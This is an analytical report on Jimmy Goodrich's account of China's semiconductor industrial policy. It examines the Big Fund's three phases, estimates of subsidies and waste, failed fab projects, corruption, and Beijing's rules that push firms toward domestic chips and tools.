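# Jimmy Goodrich on China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy and the Big Fund

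## Who is Jimmy Goodrich, and what policies does he analyze?

Jimmy Goodrich is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy. Much of his work concerns the Chinese government's effort to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. That effort entered its current stage in June 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for chips and proposed an investment fund to help pay for it. The fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. Beijing has since added second and third phases to the fund, each larger than the one before.

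China is making this effort because it assembles more electronics than it can make chips for. In 2020 it produced 36 percent of the world's electronics and imported $378 billion worth of chips to put in them, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021). Chinese companies had 7.6 percent of world chip sales.

### Career and interests

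Goodrich lived in China for more than seven years and speaks fluent Mandarin. *Jimmy Goodrich*, his current biography at the University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), describes this period as seven years in China's technology sector. His jobs there were in policy work. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Jimmy Goodrich* (2016), he was director for Greater China government affairs at the network-equipment maker Cisco Systems in Beijing. He also worked for APCO Worldwide, a public affairs consultancy, and for an office that represents American information technology firms in China.

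He then moved to Washington to handle China policy at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group that has 80 member technology companies, according to its testimony (Oxman, 2026). He next spent nearly a decade as vice president for global policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's lobby. There he led work on trade, export controls and China, directed research on Chinese industrial policy, and helped secure the $52 billion for chips in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. He is now a senior fellow at IGCC and a consultant to RAND, a policy research organization.

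In its *Written Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2017), the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) calls itself "the voice of the U.S. semiconductor industry." Its members competed with subsidized Chinese firms but also sold a great many chips to Chinese customers, and the 2021 white paper reflects these conflicting interests. In it, SIA used the scale of Chinese spending to argue for American subsidies, but also warned against "wholesale decoupling" and asked for narrow export controls agreed with allies. SIA gains from a high count of Chinese subsidies, which is a reason to check its totals but does not make them wrong.

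Goodrich still works with the industry after leaving the association. IGCC reports that he advises Western technology firms, startups, venture capital firms and investors on China. IGCC does not name them, so readers cannot tell which would profit from tighter controls on China and which from looser ones.

### What he has written and said

Four texts carry most of his account, and they do not all have the same standing.

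The earliest is his April 27, 2016, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recorded in *China's 13th Five-Year Plan* (2016). Goodrich appeared as an SIA vice president, so the testimony is good evidence of what the American chip industry feared two years into the new policy, but weaker evidence of his own views. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019), a history by an analyst at the U.S. International Trade Commission, quotes a passage from the testimony and credits the assessment to SIA. In that passage, Goodrich warned that Chinese policies might create artificial demand for domestic chips, gradually shut out foreign ones, force companies to hand over technology, and add factory capacity without market demand for it.

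*China's Evolving Semiconductor Strategy* (Goodrich, 2024), a short IGCC article, is the best single source for Goodrich's judgment of the first ten years. He stated that the views in it were his alone. The article came out on May 29, 2024, five days after the third phase of the Big Fund was registered, so what he wrote about the new money is a forecast.

Two months later, Goodrich published a much longer working paper, *China's Evolving Fortress Economy* (2024). It uses speeches by Xi Jinping and Communist Party documents to argue that China is preparing its economy to withstand severe shocks, including war. Most of the evidence concerns grain, energy, stockpiles and supply chains in general. The paper mentions chips only in passing, so it can support a claim about the leadership's motives but provides little evidence about how the chip program works.

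The fourth text is an interview with the Hoover Institution, recorded on December 2, 2024. In it he gives his fullest explanation of who sets the targets, who spends the money, and why so much of it is wasted, though he offers few figures. Asked what the Biden administration should have done differently, he named better enforcement of the export controls, an answer that differs somewhat from his old employer's emphasis.

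The 2021 SIA white paper names no author. Goodrich directed the association's research on Chinese industrial policy at the time and may well have shaped the paper, but its words and numbers are SIA's.

Since then he has mostly written on neighboring subjects. *James Goodrich*, his page at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists a January 2025 event on Huawei, the Chinese telecom and chip-design company, and a February 2025 commentary on chip and AI deals in the Middle East. In 2026, Feith and Goodrich's *China Presses a Weakness in America's Tech Policy* described instruction set architectures, which define the commands software can give a processor, as a new choke point that Washington had barely considered. His main statements on the Big Fund therefore date from 2024, and testing them against later results requires other people's data.

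### How a chip is made

Engineers first design a chip with specialized software, laying out millions or billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. A fab then builds the design in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines deposit a thin film, a lithography machine prints a pattern on it with light, and other machines etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The fab repeats these steps many times. Finally, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, seals each one in a casing with electrical contacts, and tests it.

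Some companies, such as Intel and Samsung, do all of this themselves, while others do only one part. "Fabless" companies such as Qualcomm only design chips, and foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC or China's SMIC manufacture chips that other companies design. VerWey cites an SIA estimate that design and manufacturing each account for 45 percent of a chip's value, and packaging and testing for the other 10 percent. China's early strength was in packaging and testing. Its firms held 38 percent of the outsourced market for that work in 2020, according to SIA.

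The chip industry names each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, after a length in nanometers (billionths of a meter). A human hair is about 75,000 nanometers wide. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area, although the number is now closer to a brand name than a measurement of anything on the chip.

Cars, appliances and factory machines run largely on older chips. Goodrich counts everything at 28 nm and above as "mature," but other writers use different cutoffs. In 2019, VerWey used "legacy" only for 65 nm and above, so two estimates of China's share of older chips may cover different factories.

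### The 2014 Guidelines and Made in China 2025

Beijing had been making plans for semiconductors since 1956, with repeated disappointments. The State Council's Guidelines of June 2014 were more detailed and better funded than the earlier plans. They aimed to bring the main parts of the industry to advanced international levels by 2030. *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (Tiffert, 2023) lists the nearer goals as mastering manufacturing down to 16–14 nm and having strong Chinese companies in design, packaging, equipment and materials. To meet these goals, the State Council proposed the national fund, tax relief, and recruiting foreign engineers and managers.

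It also created a leading group, a committee of senior officials meant to coordinate ministries, with a panel of experts to advise it. By 2024 Goodrich thought this stage was complete. He wrote that China had its plan, fund and advisory group, and that the remaining task was coordination, which had passed to a new central body for science and technology.

The State Council issued *Made in China 2025* in 2015, eleven months after the Guidelines. The plan aimed to upgrade manufacturing as a whole and set milestones for 2020 and 2025. It covered ten sectors, including farm machinery and aircraft. Chips fell under the first sector, next-generation information technology.

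Accounts differ on what this plan's best-known figure, 70 percent, refers to. SIA described it as a goal for self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025. Tiffert reads it the same way, as a share of China's chip consumption, with an interim target of 40 percent for 2020.

The Chinese wording is broader. In the preface to a 2016 catalog of industrial basics, *工业四基发展目录*, a state advisory committee on manufacturing strategy (国家制造强国建设战略咨询委员会) restated the goal that by 2025 China should be able to supply for itself 70 percent of its "core basic components" and "key basic materials." The Chinese term for components includes electronic parts, so the target would cover chips along with many other products. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing's 'Made in China 2025' plan isn't dead, it's out of control* also describes the target broadly, as 70 percent of critical components across a range of high-tech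 industries. Lee, at the same newspaper, reported a former minister's slightly higher figure of 75 percent of key components by 2025, with chips as one example.

Some products also had their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* lists some of the home-market shares that Chinese firms were to hold between 2025 and 2030, including 80 percent for mobile devices and high-performance computers. A technology roadmap of October 2015, 国家制造强国建设战略咨询委员会's *《中国制造 2025》重点领域技术路线图* (2015), gave more detail. VerWey attributes the roadmap to the State Council, but its title page names the same advisory committee, so it is expert guidance and not a cabinet order.

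The broader reading is better supported because it rests on the Chinese text. China could have reached 70 percent across the whole basket with chips far below that level, so a shortfall in chips alone would not prove that the plan had missed its target. Outside analysts often measure chips against the 70 percent figure, which is a reasonable guide to the scale of the ambition but a weaker guide to what Beijing formally promised.

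Beijing stopped using the slogan after the United States and Europe objected, and by 2023 Tiffert judged that the targets had "proved unrealistic." New targets have followed. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that the goal is 80 percent by 2030. This target does concern chips specifically, but it came from 13 company executives, not the State Council.

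### The three phases of the Big Fund

The Big Fund buys stakes in chip companies rather than giving them grants. Each phase is a separate company with its own investors, and the size usually quoted is the amount those investors have committed to pay in, not the amount already spent.

| Phase | Set up | Capital | In dollars | Main shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | September 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | about $21 billion | Ministry of Finance 36.74%, China Development Bank Capital 22.29%, China Tobacco 11.14% |
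| II | October 2019 | 204.2 billion yuan | $28.9 billion | Ministry of Finance about 11%; also China Development Bank Capital, China Tobacco, three telecom operators and local government companies |
| III | May 24, 2024 | 344 billion yuan | $47.5 billion | Ministry of Finance 17.44%, China Development Bank Capital 10.47%, Shanghai Guosheng Group 8.72%, four large state banks 6.25% each, Bank of Communications 5.81% |

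VerWey took the first row's shareholdings from a filing by a Chinese packaging company in which the fund had invested, and the yuan total comes from TechNode's *China's new chip-focused Big Fund raises RMB 204 billion* (2019). Gao (2024), in *Beijing answers Biden's CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III*, gives a lower figure for phase I, roughly 100 billion yuan at its start, probably because other investors joined later. VerWey writes at one point that the fund was endowed with $150 billion, but his later figures show that this was the goal for national and local funds together.

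The capital on record for phase II does not support SIA's statement that it "exceeded $35 billion." Xinhua's *China sets up national manufacturing fund* (2019) puts the subscribed total at 204.2 billion yuan, which TechNode converted to about $28.9 billion at the time. Tiffert's figure of about $32 billion is consistent with the same sum converted later, when the yuan was stronger. Reaching $35 billion would require a rate of 5.8 yuan to the dollar, but the rate never fell below about 6.4 between the fund's registration and SIA's paper.

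SIA's other numbers also support the lower figure. In the same paragraph, SIA put national and local funds at a combined $73 billion. Subtracting its $25 billion for local funds and $21 billion for phase I leaves $27 billion for phase II. The registered capital, just under $29 billion, is the better figure.

On that basis, the three phases total about 687 billion yuan, or some $97 billion at the exchange rates at the time. Nearly all of it is state money. The only private investor among the 27 in phase II was San'an Optoelectronics, a Xiamen chipmaker, which put in 100 million yuan, or 0.05 percent of that phase's total.

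The mix of state investors has changed. TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) lists five big commercial banks among the 19 shareholders of phase III, with a combined stake of almost 31 percent. No commercial bank was among the main backers of the first two phases. The Ministry of Finance is still the largest single shareholder, with about 60 billion yuan, but the five banks have together committed roughly 106 billion.

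## Where did the money go, and how much was wasted?

Most of the money that analysts can trace went into building fabs. When Goodrich testified in April 2016, much of it was still unspent. He counted $21 billion in the national fund, $26 billion in local government funds, more than $7 billion already invested in domestic companies, and at least 34 foreign acquisition deals worth over $20 billion. The $7 billion probably came out of the funds, so adding all four figures would count it twice.

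By 2021 the Big Fund had invested $39 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), with 69.7 percent of that, or about $27 billion, going to chip manufacturing. The SIA also counted more than 15 local funds totaling $25 billion. Goodrich's figure for local funds from five years earlier was slightly higher, so the two counts probably cover different funds.

Chip companies also get state support outside the funds. SIA cites an OECD study which found that four state-backed Chinese chip companies received $4.85 billion in below-market loans between 2014 and 2018, 98 percent of the total for the 21 companies studied. In 2020 Beijing expanded its tax breaks to exempt some chipmakers for up to ten years, which SIA thought could be worth over $20 billion. Companies also get free or discounted land and lower utility rates. SIA (2025) lists much the same channels.

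SIA estimated that grants, equity investments and low-interest loans totaled more than $50 billion, in addition to the funds. It did not explain how it separated those equity investments from the shares the funds had bought, so it may have counted some money twice.

### Why the totals differ

SIA's figure of $73 billion for national and local funds does not follow from the numbers printed beside it, and calculating the total three ways gives three different results.

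| What goes into the sum | Billions of dollars | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Phases I and II as SIA printed them, plus local funds | 21 + 35 + 25 | 81 |
| Big Fund money already invested, plus local funds | 39 + 25 | 64 |
| Registered capital of phases I and II at 7.1 yuan to the dollar, plus local funds | 48 + 25 | 73 |

The last row is the most likely explanation. Together, the two phases had about 343 billion yuan in registered capital, and the exchange rate was roughly 7.1 when phase II was set up. If that explanation is right, SIA's total is a reasonable count of capital, even though the figure for phase II is inflated.

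A fund that buys shares gets an asset in return, so the subsidy is only the amount it pays above what a private investor would have paid. If it pays 10 billion yuan for shares that a private investor would have bought for 8 billion, the subsidy is 2 billion, although the announced figure will be 10 billion. The fund's registered capital and the amount it has invested therefore don't measure the subsidy. Even if the shares later double in price and the state makes a profit, the company still had cheap capital when it needed it.

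Caixin's *China Chip Fund Cashes Out Some of Its Holdings* (2021) reports that the Big Fund's first phase was already selling some of its shares at a profit that year. Because the state may get its money back, comparing the fund's capital with American chip grants overstates Chinese support in one respect. The comparison also understates that support by leaving out the loans, land and tax breaks.

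### Local government funds

Local totals are the least reliable because of how the funds raise money. A government "guidance fund" starts with limited public money and relies on the state's name to attract other investors. Shuli Ren, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times in 2022, describes a general industrial fund that Hubei province set up in 2015. The province put in 40 billion yuan and hoped to raise 200 billion for a group of sub-funds, which were supposed to attract another 1 trillion. The province's own money was about 4 percent of the largest figure.

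Much of the rest of the money in such funds came from banks' wealth-management products and from local government financing vehicles, which are companies that local governments use to borrow. Ren objects that this arrangement let companies already in debt borrow even more.

Shanghai still uses the method on a smaller scale. In January 2026 three city funds chose 17 sub-funds, four of them for chips, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The city's funds planned to contribute 4.71 billion of a combined 22.89 billion yuan, about a fifth. Shanghai has also enlarged its chip fund elevenfold to 6 billion yuan, according to DQIndia's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*.

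State insurers have also joined in. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) describes a $737 million chip fund planned by China Life. A count of the Big Fund alone would exclude this money.

### Foreign acquisitions

Foreign takeovers ran into trouble early. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group affiliated with Tsinghua University in Beijing, made the largest attempt, a $23 billion bid for the American memory maker Micron. The bid failed, as American Affairs' *The Purges That Upended China’s Semiconductor Industry* recounts. Goodrich's total of just over $20 billion for 34 deals probably excludes it, since the bid alone was larger than that.

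The US government then blocked several purchases on national security grounds. In December 2016, President Obama stopped a Fujian investment fund from buying the German chip equipment maker Aixtron for 670 million euros, according to Fortune's *Why China Poses a Threat to the U.S. Semiconductor Market* (2017).

Phase III has since acquired an interest in a foreign supplier by a less direct route, without the Big Fund having to bid for a foreign company itself. In 2025 a group led by the Chinese parts maker Fortune Precision bought control of a Chinese holding company whose main asset was Compart, a Singapore-based maker of gas-flow parts for chipmaking equipment. 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026) reported that a phase III sub-fund bought into the company the group had used for the purchase in July 2026, more than a year after the takeover.

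### Phase III so far

Phase III invested its first 160 billion yuan around the start of 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund Phase 3*. That money went to sub-funds, which choose the companies to invest in.

TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes the fund's shift from mature fabs toward advanced packaging, equipment, materials and AI chips. Some of the known deals are small. One sub-fund paid 300 million yuan for 31.58 percent of a company that owns designs for car-camera and display chips. Another put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, which makes machines for bonding and stacking chips.

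Phase III has widened its interests but still pays for fabs. In October 2026 one of its sub-funds took 15 percent of a fab company in Wuxi that belongs to the foundry Hua Hong, according to 第一财经's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资至41.7亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026). The company's registered capital rose to $4.17 billion, so the stake represents about $625 million. The two earlier, smaller deals together come to only about $110 million.

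Those three stakes add up to roughly 5 billion yuan, or 1.5 percent of phase III's capital. Other deals have no public price. There is even less information about a 60 billion yuan national AI fund that phase III helped finance. In October 2026 an industry ministry official said the fund had invested in a number of good projects. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) pointed out that the official gave neither names nor amounts. It is too early to judge how well phase III has spent its money.

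### The "venture capital state"

In his December 2024 Hoover Institution interview, Goodrich said that much of the earlier money was wasted, but he did not regard this as proof that the policy failed. In his account, Beijing sets a distant target, such as a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and deliberately says little about how to reach it. Governors, mayors, entrepreneurs and the heads of state-owned enterprises have to work that out, and local financing vehicles hand out much of the cash. Two or three chip companies may get money to make the same product, and officials then back whichever does best.

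Goodrich said the waste is "kind of by design." A venture capital investor expects most investments to fail and profits from the few that succeed. He called China a "venture capital state," a term he credited to others, and said its political system tolerates failed investments better than the American one does.

Goodrich's later remarks in the interview weaken the comparison with venture capital. Private investors want a return in five or ten years, but officials who hold shares also care about jobs and whether a new factory will go up in their district. A mayor with those aims has good reason to keep a losing company alive, whereas a venture capitalist would let it fail.

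Goodrich asked whether Beijing can afford this method as China's economy slows, and concluded that the leadership would keep paying. According to a report by the think tank ITIF, quoted in Alliance for American Manufacturing's *China is Five Years Behind Global Competitors in Chip Innovation*, he estimated that true self-sufficiency would take at least another $1 trillion, about ten times the capital of the Big Fund's three phases.

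### State ownership

Goodrich complained that China's method favors the wrong companies. He said private entrepreneurs carried out most industrial policy in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, through companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Sony. In China, he said, most of the government's money goes to state-owned groups such as China Resources, the aviation group AVIC and Tsinghua Unigroup, rather than to private firms such as Tencent or Alibaba. He saw Huawei's work with state companies as a possible exception.

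The OECD's loan figures support him, since almost all the cheap borrowing in that study went to four state-backed companies. SIA also found that the state directly or indirectly owned or controlled 43 percent of the registered capital in China's chip industry. That share is large, and the Big Fund's own purchases raise it, but it is less than half.

The Big Fund did not control Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a memory-chip maker in Wuhan, although Ren notes that it supplied 49 percent of the company's initial capital, while YMTC's parent, Unigroup, put in 13 percent. Ren describes government funds in general as passive shareholders, and thinks state backing made it easy for companies to borrow too much. Goodrich warned against governments having "overriding control" of companies, but Unigroup seems to have had nearly the opposite problem, with a great deal of state money and too little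 supervision.

### Does the state know how to exit?

Goodrich also said China does not know how to exit its investments. He said Taiwan's government started with 48.5 percent of TSMC and protected it from market pressure for over two decades. Taiwan and South Korea cut back their support once their companies had succeeded, so the companies would not come to depend on it.

This was already out of date in 2024 as a statement about selling shares, because the Big Fund had begun to sell by 2021. The sales have since become routine. In November 2025 the fund's first phase planned to sell up to 3 percent of the equipment maker Piotech, worth about 2.6 billion yuan, according to Wei (2025), in *China's Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms Piotech, Yandong*. It had just cut its stake in Naura, another equipment maker, to below 5 percent after nearly a decade.

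The Big Fund sold more of its chip stakes early in 2026, Caixin reported in *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026). Some reductions were small. The fund's stake in the chip designer Telink fell from 6.93 percent to 5.97 percent, according to *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, a summary of Caixin's reporting.

The fund has held on to its most important companies. In June 2026 it became SMIC's third-largest shareholder, after SMIC issued shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to the fund and four other investors in exchange for their 49 percent of a Beijing subsidiary (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The fund swapped its stake in the subsidiary, a factory company, for a larger position in the parent. The fund's first two phases together hold over 23 percent of YMTC, according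 to TrendForce.

State money that leaves the chip industry through one deal sometimes returns through another. Phase III invested in Tuojing Jianke, a spin-off from Piotech, whose shares phase I was selling. In June 2026, YMTC agreed to sell control of its foundry unit to an investment company owned by the local government, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker YMTC Cedes Control of Foundry Unit Ahead of Mega IPO* (2026).

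State funds are often slow to exit their investments. 每经网's *基金更小，投向更硬* (2026) reports that state-run private equity funds, a category that excludes government investment funds, had exited only 26 to 30 percent of the direct investments they made from 2018 to 2020. These funds invest in many industries, though chips were the top target of their direct investments in 2026.

Goodrich is right that the state has not withdrawn from the industry, but wrong if he meant that it cannot sell its stakes. If Taiwan waited more than two decades with TSMC, the example he uses for comparison, a fund that dates from 2014 is not obviously late.

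### Failed projects

SIA's 2021 count is the best available measure of how many fabs failed. Chinese companies had announced more than 110 fab projects since 2014, with a planned investment of $196 billion, though they had spent far less. Forty fabs were running, 38 production lines were under construction, and work on 14 projects had stopped. That leaves about 18 projects unaccounted for. The failure rate was about 13 percent if all of those were waiting to start, and 29 percent if all of them had failed.

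Either figure is low compared with the failure rate in venture capital, where Goodrich says only two or three investments in ten may succeed. But venture capitalists usually start with small sums, while a fab costs billions. SIA's count also doesn't show how many of the 40 running fabs made money.

The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing. A district government in Wuhan and a little-known Beijing company founded it in November 2017, with plans for a $20 billion plant. The district put up 200 million yuan, and its partners promised 1.8 billion. According to NPR's *A Cautionary Tale For China's Ambitious Chipmakers*, one of the partners had only an elementary school education and allegedly used a false identity, while another had sold traditional medicine, alcohol and tobacco.

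They made the company look serious by hiring Chiang Shang-yi, a famous Taiwanese chip engineer, whose reputation helped it buy a lithography machine from the Dutch maker ASML. By late 2019 contractors were complaining that they had not been paid. The district took over the company in November 2020, as Fortune (2020) reported, and the plant remained a concrete shell.

NPR reports that Hongxin owed an estimated 128 billion yuan ($19.6 billion). This is almost exactly the planned cost of the whole plant, most of which Hongxin never built, so the figure is probably a mistake. The real loss must have been much smaller, though still billions of yuan.

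Hongxin was one of several failures. NPR counted six multibillion-dollar chip projects that failed within two years. Two of them, Tacoma in Nanjing and Dehuai in Huai'an, had the same co-founder, Joseph Lee, who took similar plans from one local government to the next. Like Hongxin, both companies obtained state money by promising to match it with their own investment, then failed to invest the full amount. Tacoma raised 250 million of the 2.5 billion yuan it had promised.

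Tsinghua Unigroup failed on a larger scale. At its peak it had close to 300 billion yuan in assets and 286 subsidiaries, and it had bought much of this with borrowed money. It defaulted on a bond in November 2020 and later entered bankruptcy restructuring. The newsletter ChinaTalk suggested that the government's apparent refusal to bail out Unigroup might be a sign of smarter investing, which fits Goodrich's idea that the state lets losers fail.

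YMTC, which Unigroup had helped found, survived. A 2022 article in American Affairs dismissed reports of YMTC's progress as a "nonevent" and saw little prospect of China catching up. By 2025 Ming-yen Ho, a doctoral researcher at Berkeley, placed YMTC at the technological frontier in flash memory. YMTC's success does not pay for everything Unigroup lost, but it is what we would expect if the portfolio argument is right.

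### Corruption and duplicated projects

In July 2022 the authorities detained Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo. Investigators also held at least three senior executives connected with the Big Fund and opened an inquiry into Xiao Yaqing, the minister in charge of industrial policy. Two former heads of the fund's management, Lu Jun and Ding Wenwu, were still awaiting trial in early 2026.

Losses to fraud are hard to justify as part of a portfolio strategy. An investor who backs two honest companies with different technical approaches learns something even if one fails, but Wuhan learned nothing about making chips from Hongxin. Venture capitalists also protect themselves by checking founders' backgrounds and paying out money in stages, and the local governments that backed Hongxin and Tacoma seem to have done neither properly.

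Some duplication may be useful because companies working on the same machine can push each other to improve, but a second city paying for Lee's second company brought no such benefit.

Officials in Beijing acted as if the waste was unplanned. In October 2020 a spokesperson for the national planning agency warned against duplicate chip plants and said local governments would be financially responsible for failures. ASPI Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* (2024) argues that phase III came under closer central supervision partly because of earlier fraud and corruption. "By design" fairly describes Beijing's willingness to fund competing companies, but not what happened at Hongxin.

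### Competition between local governments

Ho (2025), in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, attributes the duplication more to competition between local governments than to the size of the subsidies. Beijing judges local officials by how well their economies do, so each locality tries to build its own complete supply chain, even when another Chinese city already does part of the work better. Boyd, in *Billion Dollar Heist*, likewise connects provinces' pursuit of star projects with officials' hopes of promotion.

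This produces too many weak companies, but Ho argues that it also makes the stronger ones better. Rival suppliers cut prices, which helps the companies that buy from them. Subsidies for products such as electric cars and phones create demand for chips, and chipmakers learn to produce more cheaply as they expand to meet it. The companies that survive may then get support from the central government. Ho's examples include the memory makers CXMT in Hefei and YMTC in Wuhan, and the equipment maker SiCarrier, which Shenzhen backs.

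Goodrich and Ho agree that localities carry out most of the industrial policy, but they disagree about whether the resulting overcapacity is intentional. Ho thinks that Beijing and the localities want different things, and points out that central officials have repeatedly warned against building too much capacity. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *Semiconductors*, are closer to Goodrich. They report that many Chinese analysts regard overcapacity as "intentional inefficiency," which Beijing tolerates until the weaker companies disappear.

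Ho's account explains Hongxin better. The district wanted a flagship company for its new technology park, which gave it reason to believe the founders regardless of Beijing's strategy. Ho's claim that competition mattered more than subsidy is harder to establish. Local governments compete mainly by offering subsidies, and two of Ho's three examples also received national money. The Big Fund provided almost half of YMTC's initial capital, and its second phase directly owns about 8.7 percent of CXMT. Ho doesn't estimate how either company would have done without that money.

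## How does Beijing get its firms to buy Chinese chips and tools?

Beijing puts pressure on Chinese firms to buy domestic chips and tools, in addition to funding the companies that make them, because paying for a factory does not bring it customers. A Chinese fab that can buy a better foreign machine has little reason to take a chance on a domestic one, and a new supplier with no customers has trouble improving.

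### Procurement, standards and security reviews

In his 2016 testimony, Goodrich listed four ways Beijing could get its firms to buy Chinese chips and tools. Government agencies and state-owned enterprises could favor Chinese products. Regulators could demand that technology be "secure and controllable," a phrase that officials could easily read as "Chinese." They could also make foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access, and use security reviews against foreign products.

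These methods overlap. SIA (2017) told the US Trade Representative that "secure and controllable" policies led to forced technology transfers, and that a decade of talks had not ended the pressure to share designs or develop them in China. American chip companies could hardly leave the Chinese market, since it accounted for nearly a third of their worldwide demand in 2016.

A technical rule can move orders to Chinese suppliers without mentioning foreign firms. Hmaidi (2024), in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, gives the example of 4G mobile networks. China backed its own version of the 4G standard against the international one and licensed only its own. A phone company that preferred a European vendor's equipment for the international standard had no license to run it, so the order went to a manufacturer of the Chinese version. This was often Huawei, which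 later used its strength at home to expand abroad.

State procurement has since become stricter. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told China's telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

### From catching up to security

In 2016 Goodrich treated all this mainly as industrial policy, with China wanting its companies to catch up with foreign ones and take over their sales. By 2024 he was describing a country preparing for an emergency. If the aim is to catch up, a fab can wait until a Chinese machine is competitive, but to survive a cutoff it should buy one earlier, even if it is worse, because foreign machines may stop arriving.

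For the "fortress economy" paper, Goodrich traced a few phrases through official speeches and documents from 2018 to early 2024. The most important was "extreme situations." Another was "dual circulation," Xi's term for an economy that relies more on domestic demand and less on exports.

He found that Xi had warned of dangerous times since 2014 but first spoke of "extreme situations" in April 2020, early in the pandemic. Xi wanted a domestic supply system that was "secure and controllable", nearly the same words that American chip companies had complained about. He also wanted at least one alternative source for every important product, and he wanted other countries to depend more on China so that they would hesitate to cut it off. The five-year plan of March 2021 adopted much of this. In late 2023 the national planning agency, the NDRC, began turning it into projects, and the government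 planned to issue 1 trillion yuan of special long-term bonds in 2024 to help pay for them.

The paper mentions semiconductors only near the end, when it describes a March 2024 report in which the NDRC praised progress in securing the supply of chips, software and industrial machinery. The NDRC was assessing its own work, and Goodrich gives no figures to check its claim against. In the same report, the NDRC made "core technologies" an investment goal for 2024, and these probably include chips.

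In an August podcast interview, *Gray Rhinos and Black Swans*, Goodrich (2024) said China's chip industry was developing at a "breakout pace." His evidence was that China had been the world's largest importer of chipmaking equipment for several months, which he took as a sign of stockpiling. Stockpiling is plausible, but the imports also mean that Chinese fabs still wanted a great many foreign machines.

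Official language is good evidence of what Xi wants officials to worry about, especially when a phrase moves from a speech into a plan and then into a budget. It is much weaker evidence of what companies do afterward. Searching for phrases about danger also favors alarming passages. Xi said several times that dual circulation would not close China off, and a reader who gave those speeches equal weight would get a milder picture. The bonds are stronger evidence than the speeches, but the projects Goodrich describes mostly involve grain, energy and water.

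Goodrich was careful to say in the interview that the party had never explicitly said it was preparing for war, although scholars in state media had drawn that conclusion. The paper is less consistent about motive. It says Xi is likely acting on a growing fear of conflict, but soon afterward says it does not try to answer why China is pursuing the strategy. It also considers whether Xi exaggerates the threat to strengthen his position, and answers that he was already in firm control before the language hardened. That answer is reasonable but not decisive, since leaders in firm control also want to stay in control.

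### Huawei and the "whole of nation" model

Goodrich's complaint about state-owned companies may not apply to the newer "whole of nation" approach he described in the Hoover Institution interview. Under this approach, Beijing brings private companies into work that it used to leave to ministries and state firms. His main example is Huawei, which works with SMIC and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, combining its own management and market sense with technology from state laboratories.

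Huawei is also an unusually committed customer, because American restrictions left it little choice. According to Hmaidi, Huawei's design arm based the main chip in the Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in September 2023, on a processor it had planned to have TSMC make. SMIC made the chip instead, and other Chinese companies supplied parts such as the radio module. Many of the suppliers had received money from Huawei's investment arm, which backed 28 chip-related businesses in 2021 alone. The memory chips, however, were South Korean ones that Huawei had stockpiled.

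Huawei was also building or supporting five fabs under other companies' names and working with Chinese software firms on tools for designing 14 nm chips.

Goodrich thought the model "might be a one off," but Hmaidi's evidence partly contradicts him. Alibaba and Tencent reportedly have the job of developing RISC-V, an open-source instruction set architecture that is hard for Washington to restrict. In 2021 they joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences and others in founding a RISC-V institute in Beijing. Hmaidi says private companies had shown little interest in earlier self-reliance drives, and that Huawei's experience did the most to change their minds.

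But Chinese companies still use the British-designed ARM architecture when they can, and Alibaba built one of its own data-center chips to work with it. For them, RISC-V is insurance against a cutoff like the one Huawei has already been through. The cooperation has spread beyond Huawei, but none of the other companies Hmaidi cites has had to rebuild a whole supply chain to keep selling its main products.

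### The 50 percent rule

The toughest reported rule concerns chipmaking equipment. According to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a company seeking state approval to build or expand a fab must show through its procurement tenders that at least half the equipment will be Chinese-made. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they make allowances when supplies are tight and relax the rule for advanced production lines, where Chinese equipment is not fully available.

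Chinese fabs used to buy their advanced etching machines mostly from Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. A fab that now has to reach 50 percent Chinese equipment will struggle to do it with lithography machines, so it looks for steps where a Chinese product is good enough. Etching is one of them, and part of the business has gone to two Chinese toolmakers, Naura and AMEC. A foreign company can lose orders this way even when it is still free to sell.

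The supplier also gets to learn on a working production line. Reuters' sources said Naura had recently put its etching tools to use at 14 nm and was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line. One of them said the rule had sped up Naura's progress.

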